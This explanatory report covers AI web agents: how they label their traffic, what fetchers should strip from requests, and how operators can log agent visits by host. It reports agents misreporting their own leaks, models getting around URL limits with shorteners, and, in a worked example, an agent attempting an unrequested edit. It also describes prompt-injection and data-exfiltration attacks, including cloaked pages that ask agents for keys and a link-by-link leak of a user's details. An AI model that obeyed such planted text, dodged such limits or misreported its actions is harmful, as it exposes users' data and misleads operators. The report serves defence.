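Even when a complaint reaches the right operator, the operator may not be able to tell which run caused the problem. An operator with ten thousand runs in progress has to search by time and host, and if several agents visited the same page in the same minute, it may never identify the one responsible. A run identifier in the request label solves this problem, because the site owner can copy it from the access log into the complaint and the operator can look it up.

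Many web servers log the User-Agent header by default but not custom headers, so an identifier is more likely to be logged if it is in the User-Agent than in a header of its own. The operator can also include the identifier in the signed parts of the request, which stops an impostor from attaching it to a different request.

An identifier also reveals information. If it stays the same for a whole project, a site can group and count the project's requests, and two sites that compare logs can discover that the same project visited both. A readable name like "merger-review" would be worse because it also reveals the project's subject. Meunier and Major advise against long-lived identifiers that are unique across the web and against keys tied to one person. A random identifier for each combination of run and host avoids most of these problems, if the operator keeps the table that links it to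 the run. Any user data elsewhere in the request needs to be handled separately.

### What a site can do with the label

The oldest use is robots.txt, a text file in which a site tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone. The flood-records site might publish this one:

```
User-agent: ExampleAgent
Disallow: /corrections

User-agent: *
Disallow: /admin
```

Under the file's rules, ExampleAgent should stay away from the corrections form, and every other program should stay out of the administration pages. A program that finds its own name in the file follows the rules under that name and ignores the general ones. The file cannot enforce its rules, so it works only if the visitor reads it and complies.

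Many agents don't follow robots.txt. Google writes that its user-triggered fetchers, which include Google-Agent, generally ignore the file because a person requested the page. Amazon gives a similar reason why Amzn-User, which fetches pages to answer customers' questions, may not follow every rule. This argument is reasonable for a single page that somebody wants to read, but weaker for an agent that opens four hundred pages to answer one question.

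Site owners also struggle to keep the names up to date. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) lists 63 AI-related User-Agent names compiled from four sources. 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024) reported that hundreds of sites had blocked two names that Anthropic no longer used, but not its active crawler, ClaudeBot. Anthropic then configured ClaudeBot to obey rules written for the old names, which would be sensible for any operator that renames an agent.

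A site can enforce other rules on its own server, such as limiting an agent to one request a second, allowing it to read but not submit forms, or refusing it with status code 403. With a verified label, the site can apply these rules to one agent without affecting everyone else who uses the same cloud provider. The site's owner can also use the label to decide where to send an abuse report. Without it, the owner of a small site has only an IP address that belongs to a large cloud company, whose abuse desk may take weeks to find the customer.

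Maynard, who works on security strategy at Akamai, recommends setting rules by action, so that a shop lets agents browse its catalogue but closely examines every checkout attempt. Akamai sells the tools for doing this, but the advice is sound even for a site that writes its own rules, because an agent signed in to a customer's account can do far more harm than one reading product descriptions.

### Which agents identify themselves?

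At the end of 2025, most widely used agents had no documented label that websites could recognise. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 such agents and found no documented disclosure to websites or users for 21 of them. Seven had stable User-Agent strings and published IP ranges, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so some may have sent undocumented labels.

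By late 2026 more of the large companies had a label of some kind, though the newest consumer agents did not:

| Agent | Identification |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Dots | Signature in the cloud, none on the customer's own computer |
| Google-Agent | Name, published IP ranges and a signature on some requests |
| Amazon's Buy for Me | Name that sites cannot verify |
| Meta's Muse | None |
| Instinct, from a startup of the same name | None |

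Google describes its signing as experimental and tells site owners to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS names and User-Agent strings. In the most troubling entry, on Dots, Maynard quotes OpenAI advising customers to ask their dot to try their connected computer if a website blocks the cloud browser. The agent therefore stops sending the label after a site has used it to refuse access.

### Amazon and Muse

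Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, on September 20, 2026, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the service (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use.

By July 2026, Amazon's conditions already required every agent to put "Agent/" and its name in the User-Agent header of every request, according to an archived copy in ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements*. Agents also had to answer truthfully when asked whether they were human, avoid imitating human typing or navigation, and leave if Amazon told them to.

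Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* examines why Amazon had to rely on a contract with its own customers. Amazon's robots.txt file barred 99 named agents from the entire site, including three of Meta's crawlers, but Meta had published no agent name for Muse. Meta wrote on launch day that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, that Meta had given no notice, and that the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials.

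Amazon published no evidence for the complaint about credentials. Meta said in its launch announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. A separate component inserts the real passwords into requests as they leave, much as V7's proxy does.

Amazon evidently recognised an unlabelled agent, but neither company has explained how. The owner of a small flood-records site lacks the engineers and years of traffic data that Amazon has for this kind of work.

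### False labels and missing ones

Cequence, which sells bot detection, has published figures on both problems. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* describes an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits in one October week under the name of a popular consumer agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned an error, because attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. There were about 1.5 times as many of these visits as genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

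One telecoms company received automated traffic that presented itself as ordinary desktop browsers. The traffic appeared the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, and within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, reviewed bills and put devices into shopping carts. A browser update revealed the automation, because human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version while nearly all of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as it would if one operator had updated a fleet of cloud browsers. Cequence judged the traffic automated but not malicious, and the company let it continue under monitoring.

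Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* summarises a later report from Cequence, which found that 63% of visits under the names of Perplexity's agents were attempts to find keys, configuration files and administration pages. Cequence cautioned that this doesn't implicate Perplexity.

Cequence profits when site owners distrust labels, and its data come from businesses that pay for protection, so the proportions may not hold for the web in general. The marketplace attack is still hard to explain innocently, because a real shopping agent would not fail to sign in 414,210 times without ever looking at a product. The security firm Radware, which also sells bot protection, reached a compatible conclusion in research described by TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed*. Radware expects attackers to impersonate whichever agent has the weakest verification.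 If so, when some operators start signing their requests, impostors will switch to the names of agents whose operators don't.

### Should an agent have to identify itself?

Perplexity, maker of the Comet browser and its shopping agent, argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions. On this view, a site that admits customers has no reason to ask what software they use. Amazon replies that delivery services and travel agents say who they work for, and that software acting for a customer should do the same, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Critics suspect Amazon of protecting its own shopping assistant.

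On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, threw out an order that had kept Perplexity's Comet agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. Search Engine Journal explains that the court treated the shopper as the one visiting Amazon, because Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. The court did not decide what would follow if the software company controlled the agent's access. Muse runs in the cloud, so the ruling may not protect it. The underlying dispute between Amazon and Perplexity remains unresolved.

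However, Perplexity's argument is about what an agent is permitted to do, while a label identifies who is making the request. A lawyer with power of attorney may do anything the client could, but still signs in their own name. Banks have a particular reason to want agents to identify themselves too. Maynard notes that when an agent signs in with a customer's password, nothing in the request shows whether the customer asked for a given transfer. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer called agents' use of shared login credentials "not secure" and warned that customers who hand them over could be responsible for unwanted transactions. Agents can also harm retailers by accident. The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* mentions that Muse could hold items on The RealReal, a second-hand designer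 goods site, by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart.

The better argument for making an agent look like an ordinary browser is that labels get agents blocked. Amazon's robots.txt refuses 99 agents, all of which identify themselves by name. Engadget reports that since September 15 Cloudflare's default settings for new domains have blocked agents on pages that display advertisements. An operator that labels its traffic will therefore fail at some tasks that a competitor's unlabelled agent completes, and its customers will notice.

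Site owners who want agents to label their requests need to offer some benefit for doing so. Walmart is one of Muse's retail partners, yet its checks for human visitors interrupted Muse's shopping, which Walmart says was unintended. A verified signature would let a site exempt an agent it already wants to admit. OpenAI encourages sites that use HUMAN to make this exemption for its signed browser, letting it through sign-in and checkout.

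### Pages written for agents

A label also helps a hostile site. Spammers have long misled search engines by cloaking, which means showing different visitors different versions of a page. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, applied cloaking to agents, using a page of software documentation that looked normal to people. When the server detected an agent, it served a version that contained a request to authenticate with a secret key stored on the user's machine. He tested the page with Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn, and the attack succeeded with all three.

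That result comes from one page, one tool and three models from 2025, so it can't be used to estimate how often a current agent would comply. The recognition method will stay relevant for longer. A server can easily spot an agent by its declared name or published addresses, but it can also check for traces of automation software, connections from data centres and unnaturally regular behaviour. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines several of these signals to identify web agents, so removing the label gives limited protection against recognition.

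Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their browser details to blend in with human visitors. An operator that did this would lose the benefits of labelling and break rules such as Amazon's. Placeholder keys like V7's are a better defence against this attack. An operator should also save the page as the agent received it, because anyone who later opens the address in an ordinary browser will probably see the harmless version and conclude that nothing was wrong.

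### Valid signatures and bad conduct

A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's key signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major note that it does not show whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent following hostile instructions from a web page still signs its requests in the same way.

The person giving the instructions may also be hostile. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does. Every subscriber's agent uses the same signature. If a site exempts signed agents from its checks on failed logins, a subscriber with a list of stolen passwords can use the agent to try them without triggering those checks.

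A site also can't recognise an agent by its label when the agent gets the site's content indirectly. If an agent reads a page through a relay, the site receives the relay's label instead. The Paypers reports that after eBay restricted Muse, the agent sometimes sent users to other sites that mirrored eBay's listings. eBay's own logs would not record those visits.

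## What should a fetching tool remove from a request?

A label identifies the software and its operator. Other parts of an ordinary request concern the user or the task, and websites rarely need them to return a page. A fetcher can leave these parts out because it opens the connection and writes the request itself.

### Building a new request

A simple tool might take the agent's own request and delete the sensitive headers. This has the same weakness as a list of forbidden websites, because somebody has to think of every header in advance. A safer fetcher starts with an empty request and adds only what its rules permit:

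1. It takes the address from the tool call and ignores any headers the agent supplied.
2. It checks the address against the allowlist and any limit on length.
3. It writes a new request to that address with a fixed set of headers.
4. It adds the operator's label and, if the operator uses signatures, signs the result.
5. If the site answers with a redirect, it returns to step 2 with the new address.
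6. It passes the text of the page to the model and discards any cookies the site tried to set.

A decrypting proxy can do the same for programs in a sandbox. It has to copy a few more headers, such as the one that states the format of a POST body, or those programs stop working.

| Header | What it can reveal | What the fetcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie | The user's account, or an earlier visit by the same browser | Drops it |
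| Authorization | An account and the means to use it | Drops it |
| Referer | The page that contained the link | Drops it |
| X-Forwarded-For, Forwarded | The IP address of a machine behind the proxy | Drops it |
| traceparent, baggage | Which requests belong to one job, sometimes with a customer number | Drops it |
| User-Agent | Browser version and operating system | Replaces it with the operator's label |
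| Accept-Language | The user's languages | Replaces it with one fixed value |
| From | An employee's name, if the mailbox is personal | Replaces it with a shared mailbox |

Operators easily overlook forwarding and tracing headers because neither the user nor the model writes them. Many proxies add X-Forwarded-For by default to identify the original client to the next server. Tracing headers let an operator follow a job through its own systems, but monitoring libraries often attach them to every outgoing request, including those to outside servers.

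Suppose the agent that checks flood records for a house buyer runs in a browser that has been in use for a while. The request might look like this before the proxy rebuilds it:

```
GET /floods?town=Millford&street=Weir+Lane HTTP/1.1
Host: data.example.org
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) Chrome/149.0.0.0
Accept-Language: cy, en
Cookie: session=8c1f02
Referer: https://wiki.operator.example/clients/evans/purchase
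X-Forwarded-For: 203.0.113.24
traceparent: 00-4bf92f...-01
baggage: customer=8841
```

And afterwards:

```
GET /floods?town=Millford&street=Weir+Lane HTTP/1.1
Host: data.example.org
User-Agent: ExampleAgent/2.1 (+operator.example/agent; run=k7f2q9)
From: agent-admin@operator.example
Accept-Language: en
```

The site can still find the records and its owner knows where to complain, but the owner no longer learns that the buyer reads Welsh, that a client called Evans is buying a house, or that this is customer 8841. Only the operator can match the random run identifier in the label to the internal tracing number.

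Removing these details can break some pages. Some sites use the Accept-Language header to choose a page's language, so without it the agent has to find the Welsh version, for example, at a separate URL. Other sites set a cookie and keep redirecting the visitor to the same page until the browser sends the cookie back. A fetcher can handle those sites by keeping cookies during each fetch and deleting them afterward.

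### A study of eight browser agents

A browser holds far more personal data than a fetcher does. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight commercial agents with 15 measurements and found 30 privacy vulnerabilities, with at least two in every agent. They counted a problem only if it was absent from the agent's underlying browser, using ordinary Chrome as the baseline for agents based on Chromium.

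The total of 30 needs careful interpretation because seven consist of an agent sending pages to a model on a company's servers, which most commercial agents do. The results on tracking and disclosure are more useful for designing a fetcher.

The researchers found three tracking vulnerabilities. Browsers can limit tracking by keeping a separate store of an advertiser's cookies for each site that carries its content, so the advertiser cannot recognise the same visitor across sites. When a test page tried to write and read back 21 kinds of stored data, two agents, Amazon's Nova Act and the open-source Browser Use, separated less of it than Chrome does. A third agent, Browserbase's Director, kept browsing data between sessions without telling users and gave them no way to delete it.

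Four agents also accepted all cookies from a consent banner in at least one test, which the researchers counted separately. None of the eight sent the headers a browser can use to ask sites not to track it or sell its data.

A fetcher that runs no scripts and keeps no cookies avoids these tracking problems, but it cannot display many modern pages. An operator can use the fetcher by default and start a browser with a fresh profile for pages that need scripts or cookies.

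To test whether agents would disclose personal data, Ukani and colleagues invented a user called Sarah and gave the agents her email address, zip code, username and password by several routes, including an earlier chat message and the browser's saved data. They then asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes on a list that linked to pages on other domains. One version of the untrusted page offered a discount for personal data, and another hid the price until the visitor supplied some.

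The tests found six vulnerabilities across four agents. Claude Computer Use and Director both gave Sarah's login to the untrusted page, and in further tests they gave it her age, race and sexual orientation. Director also gave it her credit card number. ChatGPT Agent once submitted the user's zip code, which it had worked out from an IP address.

The shoe pages were artificial and the agents date from autumn 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents type private data into forms. But they show that stripping headers doesn't protect data the model itself enters. Refusing POST requests blocks most forms, but it also blocks every task that needs a POST request.

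### Credentials the agent never holds

In the study, when Claude Computer Use had read Sarah's password in an earlier message, it typed the password into the form that offered a discount. It asked the user what to do when the password was only in the browser's saved data. Keeping passwords out of the model's context therefore seems worthwhile, even apart from the risk of deliberate theft.

Credential injection, the method behind V7's placeholder keys, goes further and keeps the password or key out of the agent's whole environment. Suppose the house buyer's agent also needs a land registry that charges for access. The operator stores the registry's key on the proxy, with a rule that ties the key to one host and to GET requests under one path. A request then goes through these steps:

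1. The agent requests the page with no credential or with a placeholder.
2. The proxy deletes whatever the Authorization header contains and compares the request with the rule.
3. If the request matches, the proxy inserts the real key and sends it.
4. If the registry redirects to another host, the proxy follows without the key.
5. Before returning the page, the proxy checks it for the key, because some error pages repeat the request's headers.

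The agent can still misuse the account, since the proxy adds the key to any request that fits the rule. If the registry charges for each search, hostile instructions could make the agent run up a large bill. The operator should therefore use an account with few permissions and a spending limit.

This works well for services that accept a key in a header. It is much harder for sites with a sign-in form and one-time codes, because the proxy or a separate program has to complete the login and keep the session cookie. If that is impractical, the agent needs a browser that is already signed in. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends a separate browser profile with only the accounts the task requires and no unlocked personal password manager. It warns that an incognito window does not isolate accounts if the login state is still available.

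In all of these cases, the site learns which account made the request. An operator can reveal less about individual users by having many of them share one organisational account, if the site's terms allow it. But no fetcher can hide a user from a service that the user has signed in to.

### Naming the operator and hiding the user

Labelling an agent's traffic need not identify its user. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, recorded the User-Agent header that Anthropic's consumer app sends when it fetches a page. The header contains the name Claude-User and a contact address at Anthropic, but nothing about the person who asked. A site owner can block the agent or complain about it without learning who used it.

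Labelling traffic does conflict with privacy when the operator and the user are nearly the same. If a two-person law firm runs its own agent to read a company's accounts, the company can identify the firm from the label and perhaps guess that a lawsuit is coming. The firm may get more privacy from a large provider's fetcher, because a great many customers share its label.

An evaluator testing how an agent behaves in an ordinary online shop may also not want the shop to know about the test, because the shop could serve a different page or mention the test in text that the model then reads. A label such as "ExampleEval" would reveal the test and spoil the result. The evaluator can instead use the agent's normal label, which is accurate and doesn't mention the test.

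If even the operator's name would reveal too much, the evaluator should build its own test site, as Ukani and colleagues did, or use stored pages. Sending unlabelled test traffic to someone else's live site puts all the risk on the site's owner, who has nobody to contact about it.

### Data in the address

The rebuilt request still contains the address the model supplied. A fetcher can delete some query values used only to track visitors, and the study of browser agents found that Comet and Browser Use do this. But the fetcher cannot delete "street=Weir+Lane" without losing the flood records, and it has no general way to tell a street name from a stolen password.

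The amount of data an address can carry is easy to calculate. Capital letters, small letters, digits, the hyphen and the underscore make 64 characters that can appear in an address without special treatment. Since 64 is 2 to the power of 6, each character can carry 6 bits, and 8 bits make a byte:

| Free characters | One request | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,500 bytes | 150 kilobytes |
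| 200 | 150 bytes | 15 kilobytes |

Without compression, 1,500 bytes can hold about 250 words of English, and 150 bytes can hold a name, a postal address and a telephone number. A tighter length limit slows the theft of a large document, but many passwords and keys fit easily within 150 bytes. The operator also has to limit the number of requests. Five requests with 200 free characters each can carry at most 750 bytes in their addresses.

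Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the tool's documentation, gives a maximum address length of 250 characters. The host and path often use about 50, which leaves roughly the 200 shown in the table. The tool also refuses addresses that appear to contain a key or password, unless the developer's instructions or the user's message included it. This check helps prevent careless leaks, but an attacker can ask for the data in a disguised form.

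Length limits also block some legitimate pages, because search results and download links often have long addresses. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and Search Engine Journal report that several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, got around such limits with URL shorteners, which redirect a short address to a long one. A fetcher should therefore apply its rules to every address in a redirect chain, and an operator has little reason to put a shortener on an allowlist.

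### Which addresses may the fetcher open?

A stricter approach stops the model from composing addresses at all, as Anthropic's fetcher does by opening only those already in the conversation. Not every part of the conversation counts, and the default rules are as follows:

| Where the address appeared | Result |
|---|---|
| A message from the user | Permitted |
| A result from the developer's own tools | Permitted |
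| An earlier web search or fetched page | Permitted |
| Only the model's own output | Refused |
| Only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Refused |
| A result from Anthropic's code execution tool or a connector to an outside service | Refused |

Willison thinks the most protective part of the rule is refusing addresses that come from the model's own output. This stops the usual attack, in which the model adds private data to the end of an address, even if the instructions have thoroughly misled it.

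The rule is weaker where an attacker can influence a permitted source. Willison points out that many applications paste outside text, such as an email, into what the software treats as the user's message. A developer's own tool may also repeat text that the model wrote. For example, if a tool runs the model's code and returns the output, the code can print an address that the model composed, and the fetcher will accept it because it appears in a tool result.

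In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that links on fetched pages left another gap. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes a page that told AI assistants to authenticate themselves by finding their user's profile. To reach it, the agent had to follow a series of links, one letter at a time, and its choices spelled out the user's private data. Each fetch obeyed the rule because the address had appeared on an earlier page. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

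A limit on the number of fetches would have helped, because each choice among 26 links carries only about 4.7 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 26), and five such choices carry about 23 bits, or three bytes. Anthropic's tool has no such limit by default. A limit on address length would not have helped, because each choice carries the same amount of information however short the addresses are.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, paid Paul no bounty, and stopped the fetcher from following links in pages it had fetched. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* reports the same change and says it prevents the attack for now. Under this rule, an agent can't follow links from a site's table of contents and has to find each page by search.

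The change does not appear to be the default for developers. Anthropic's documentation for its programming interface, in an edition that names the recent model Opus 5.5, still accepts links from earlier fetched pages. A developer can turn this off with a setting called "url_sources":

```json
"url_sources": {
  "client_tool_results": {"type": "none"},
  "server_tool_results": {
    "type": "only",
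    "tools": [{"type": "tool_reference", "name": "web_search"}]
  }
}
```

With these values, the fetcher accepts only addresses from user messages and web searches. This is a sensible starting point for any agent that handles private data, and developers can relax it for tasks that require following links.

A list of permitted domains gives stronger protection, though Willison considers it tricky to find domains that no attacker could use to receive data. Anthropic also warns that letters from other alphabets can make a hostile domain look identical to a permitted one, so the list should use plain Latin characters.

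### What the website can still observe

The site still receives an IP address, and the way a client opens an encrypted connection also identifies its software. The ciphers and options in the ClientHello message, and their order, vary between programs. A tool called JA4 condenses them into a short code that a site can compare with stored codes. The site can then easily spot a fetcher that claims to be Chrome but connects like a Python library.

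Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested how much these traces reveal. Between January and May 2026 they ran test websites with various bot defences and had six AI agents fill in a form on them. They recorded the connection, headers and browser characteristics, without relying on behaviour over several visits. All three together distinguished every agent from human visitors and from the other agents. Attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect.

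This is a poor result for an operator that wants its agents to pass as people, but it matters less for user privacy. If a thousand users share one fetcher, the site sees the same software and the same few IP addresses for all of them, which makes them harder to tell apart. A user whose agent drives the browser on their own laptop doesn't get this protection.

The timing of requests and the choice of pages reveal more about the user. Someone who looks up floods on Weir Lane and, a minute later, the admission rules of the nearest school is probably a parent thinking of moving there. Two websites that compare logs may be able to match the visits by time and IP address. An operator can add delays or send different runs through different addresses, but delays slow the agent, and a large pool of addresses makes its traffic harder for sites to recognise.

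*AgentTell* (2026) examined how agents' choices can reveal private information. Agents read the information on one website, then used another to carry out a task that did not require it. The user had forbidden them to disclose the information and neither site contained hostile instructions, but the agents' actions on the second site revealed it in 61.1% of sessions. When the information was the user's affiliation, agents took the matching route through the second site in 90.3% of sessions.

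Stripping headers cannot prevent this leak, because ordinary clicks reveal the information. The operator can split the work into separate runs, so that the model browsing the second site has never read the first. The operator should not rely on the agent to report a leak, because in 34.5% of the leaking sessions the agent's final answer told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

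## How does a log organised by host show where agents have been?

If an agent can leak information and then tell its user that it disclosed nothing, the operator needs a record of its traffic that does not depend on the agent. Most operators already keep transcripts, which show clearly what one run did because they hold its instructions, tool calls and results in order. To find out which runs contacted a particular website, however, the operator would have to search every transcript for the site's name. That search would return runs in which the agent merely read a page that mentioned the site. It would also miss runs in which a script assembled the address from parts or a redirect led to a host the model never named.

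The search can also cover a very large number of transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* indicates the scale at a large company. With a log organised by host, the operator looks up the host, gets a list of the runs that reached it and reads only those transcripts.

### What goes into each record

The proxy is the best place to write the log, because every request passes through it and the agent cannot skip the logging. An article from CNCF, the foundation behind much of the open-source software that runs cloud services, describes a small working version. NGINX, a common web server, acts as the proxy and writes one record per request. A separate program collects the records and either stores them or passes them to security tools.

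A record for the flood-records request might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-06-03 09:14:02 UTC | Matching the record to a site's access log |
| Run | r-02718 | Finding the transcript |
| Model version | example-model-4.1 | Finding other runs of the same model |
| Tool | shell | Telling a script's download from a click in a browser |
| Host | data.example.org | Looking up one site |
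| Registered domain | example.org | Looking up all of one owner's hosts |
| IP address | 192.0.2.44 | Answering questions about a machine or network |
| Method | GET | Separating probable reads from probable changes |
| Path, or its hash | /floods | Finding the page |
| Status | 200 | Checking whether the site accepted the request |
| Bytes sent and received | 412 and 18,230 | Spotting uploads |
| Live or cached | Live | Checking whether the request reached the site |
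| Rule applied | flood_records, allowed | Explaining the proxy's decision |

An operator that puts a random identifier in each request's label should also store the identifier in the log, so that the log can serve as the table linking identifiers to runs.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, already has names for many of these fields. Its *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans* requires the method, host, port and full address for every outgoing request. The sizes of requests and responses are optional, so an operator who wants to spot uploads has to turn them on. The conventions have no field for the run or the proxy's rule, so the operator has to add both. If a program inside the sandbox writes the record, every request appears to go to the proxy's IP address, because the program connects only to the proxy.

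The "live or cached" field shows whether a run contacted the site. If the agent read a stored copy, the site received no request from that run, though it received one when the cache first fetched the page. The log should also record refused requests, because an agent that failed to reach a site may try again another way.

A rule's name in a log means little once somebody has edited the policy. To address this, the firewall in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents as automated jobs on code repositories, saves a snapshot of the policy with the access log and the record of each decision, according to GitHub.

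Storing a hash of each path instead of the path itself gives users some protection. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and identical paths always give the same code. If a site's owner supplies a path from the site's own log, the operator can hash it and look for a match. An ordinary hash gives weak protection because anyone with the log could hash a list of likely paths and compare. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret, prevents this if the operator keeps the secret separate from the log. Hashing also stops the operator from searching for every path that starts with "/corrections", which is often the more useful search.

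When the model provider runs the fetcher, the operator can copy the URL from each tool call into the log and leave the IP address blank.

### From records to an index

An index groups the records by host and run. For each record, the indexing program does the following:

1. It looks for an existing entry with the same host and run.
2. If there is none, it creates one, with the record's time as both first and last contact.
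3. If there is one, it moves the first or last contact where necessary.
4. It adds one to the count of live, cached or refused requests, and adds the bytes sent to the site.

Suppose an operator makes 10,000 runs in June with 200 requests each. That produces 2 million records. At about 300 bytes per record, the log is 600 megabytes. If each run contacts 12 hosts on average, the index has 120,000 entries.

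At this size a computer can search the full log in seconds, so the operator hardly needs an index for speed. The operator may still want one for privacy, because it can delete the detailed records and keep the index. An operator that makes 10,000 runs a day will have 730 million records after a year, and at that size an index makes searches much faster.

Two existing tools come close to this design:

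| | Docker Sandboxes | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Organised by | Sandbox and host | Domain |
| Runs | Name of the sandbox | Number of each run |
| Times | Last contact only | None |
| Requests | Count, with allowed and blocked hosts listed apart | Counts of allowed and blocked requests |
| Bytes sent | None | None |

The Docker entries come from Docker's *Network policies*, and the GitHub entries come from the code reference in pkg.go.dev's *cli Package* (2026). GitHub has one command that audits a single run and another that reports on several. According to GitHub's *Auditing Workflows*, the second command covers the ten most recent runs unless the user asks for more.

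Neither summary alone is enough to establish where an agent went in June. If a sandbox contacted a site in June and again in July, Docker's log gives only the July time. GitHub's firewall records the time of each request, so a user could check those records. Developers mostly use such tools to fix an allowlist, which needs much less history. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI*, for example, tells developers to run a newer version of Docker's log command when the sandbox has blocked a domain they need.

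### A question about June

In September, the agency that publishes the flood records asks the operator whether its agents contacted the agency's site in June. The operator searches the index:

```sql
SELECT run, host, first_contact, live, cached, refused, bytes_sent
FROM host_index
WHERE registered_domain = 'example.org'
  AND last_contact  >= '2026-05-31 23:00'
  AND first_contact <  '2026-06-30 23:00'
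ORDER BY first_contact;
```

The odd-looking times are deliberate. The log uses UTC, and the agency is in Britain, where June begins an hour earlier by that clock. The two conditions find every run whose contact with the site overlapped June, including one that began in May. The search returns four runs:

| Run | Host | First contact (UTC) | Live | Cached | Refused | Bytes sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
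| r-02718 | data.example.org | 3 June, 09:14 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2,472 |
| r-04410 | data.example.org | 11 June, 22:05 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| r-06093 | forms.example.org | 19 June, 14:32 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 21,300 |
| r-08855 | data.example.org | 27 June, 03:40 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 412 |

The operator can already tell the agency that three runs sent it nine requests. The run on 11 June read stored copies. Somebody has to read the transcripts to explain the others.

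The run on 3 June belongs to the house buyer. On 19 June a user asked an agent to report a blocked drain, and the agent filled in the agency's form and attached a map, which accounts for the 21,300 bytes. The last run is worrying because the agent tried to correct what it took for an error in the flood records, which nobody had asked it to do. The proxy refused the POST request, so the agency's data did not change, but the operator should still investigate the attempt.

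At five minutes each, these four transcripts take 20 minutes to read. All 10,000 would take more than 800 hours.

The operator should send the agency the times, methods and paths of the requests so that the agency can compare them with its own access log. If the agency's log contains a request labelled with the operator's name that is missing from the operator's log, either somebody forged the label or an agent reached the agency by a route the operator doesn't log.

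### Host name, registered domain or IP address

The operator found the drain report only because it searched by registered domain. A search for data.example.org, the name the agency would probably have given, would have missed forms.example.org. But each choice of key has its own errors:

| Key | What a search can miss | What it can wrongly include |
|---|---|---|
| Full host name | The owner's other hosts | Other people's pages on a host that many users share |
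| Registered domain | The owner's sites under a different domain | Other customers of a hosting company that gives each one a subdomain |
| IP address | Requests that went to the site's other addresses | Every other site at the same address |

A registered domain is the part of a host name that somebody can buy, such as example.org. A program cannot find it by taking the last two parts of the host name, because people register three-part names under co.uk, and the program would treat every company there as one site. Elastic's *Destination Fields*, which defines log fields for a widely used search system, warns against this shortcut and recommends the Public Suffix List. Volunteers at Mozilla maintain this list of endings under which people can register names, because no algorithm can work out what the endings are.

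The Public Suffix List also helps with shared hosting. A company that gives each customer a subdomain can apply to have its domain added to the list's private section, and programs that use the list then treat each customer as a separate site. Some hosting companies never apply. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against spam and other online abuse, counted 9,087 entries in the list, all selected by hand. An operator should therefore store the full host name in every record, so that it can recalculate the registered domain from a newer list.

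IP addresses are the least useful of the three keys. Many large sites use a content delivery network, whose servers around the world answer requests for them. Thousands of unrelated sites may share one of the network's addresses, and a site may use dozens of addresses in a week. If the flood agency used such a network, a search by IP address could return hundreds of runs that never accessed its records.

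Some traffic, however, has no host name because a program connected straight to an IP address. A reverse lookup can return a name for the address, but these names are easy to fake. OpenTelemetry's *General attributes* recommends recording the address without doing a reverse lookup.

The operator can index both the full host name and the registered domain, search the domain first, and use the IP address when there is no host name.

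### Redirects, hidden names and page components

If a site redirects the agent, the log needs an entry for every step. OpenTelemetry recommends a separate record for each attempt, with a counter that rises with each resend. For software that cannot do this, it allows one record of the original address. A request that began at a link shortener and ended at a government site would then appear only under the shortener. A proxy avoids this problem because it receives each step as a new request, but a log written inside a fetcher may omit the later hosts.

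Encrypted Client Hello has a limited effect on the log, because a program that uses a proxy still has to give the proxy the host's name.

The hostname given to the proxy may differ from the one inside the encrypted request. Docker warns that traffic can use this mismatch to bypass a filter through a permitted domain. A proxy that decrypts the request can record both hostnames and raise an alert when they differ. If the operator has exempted a host from decryption, the log contains only the hostname given to the proxy, and the record should be marked "not inspected" so that readers don't trust it too much.

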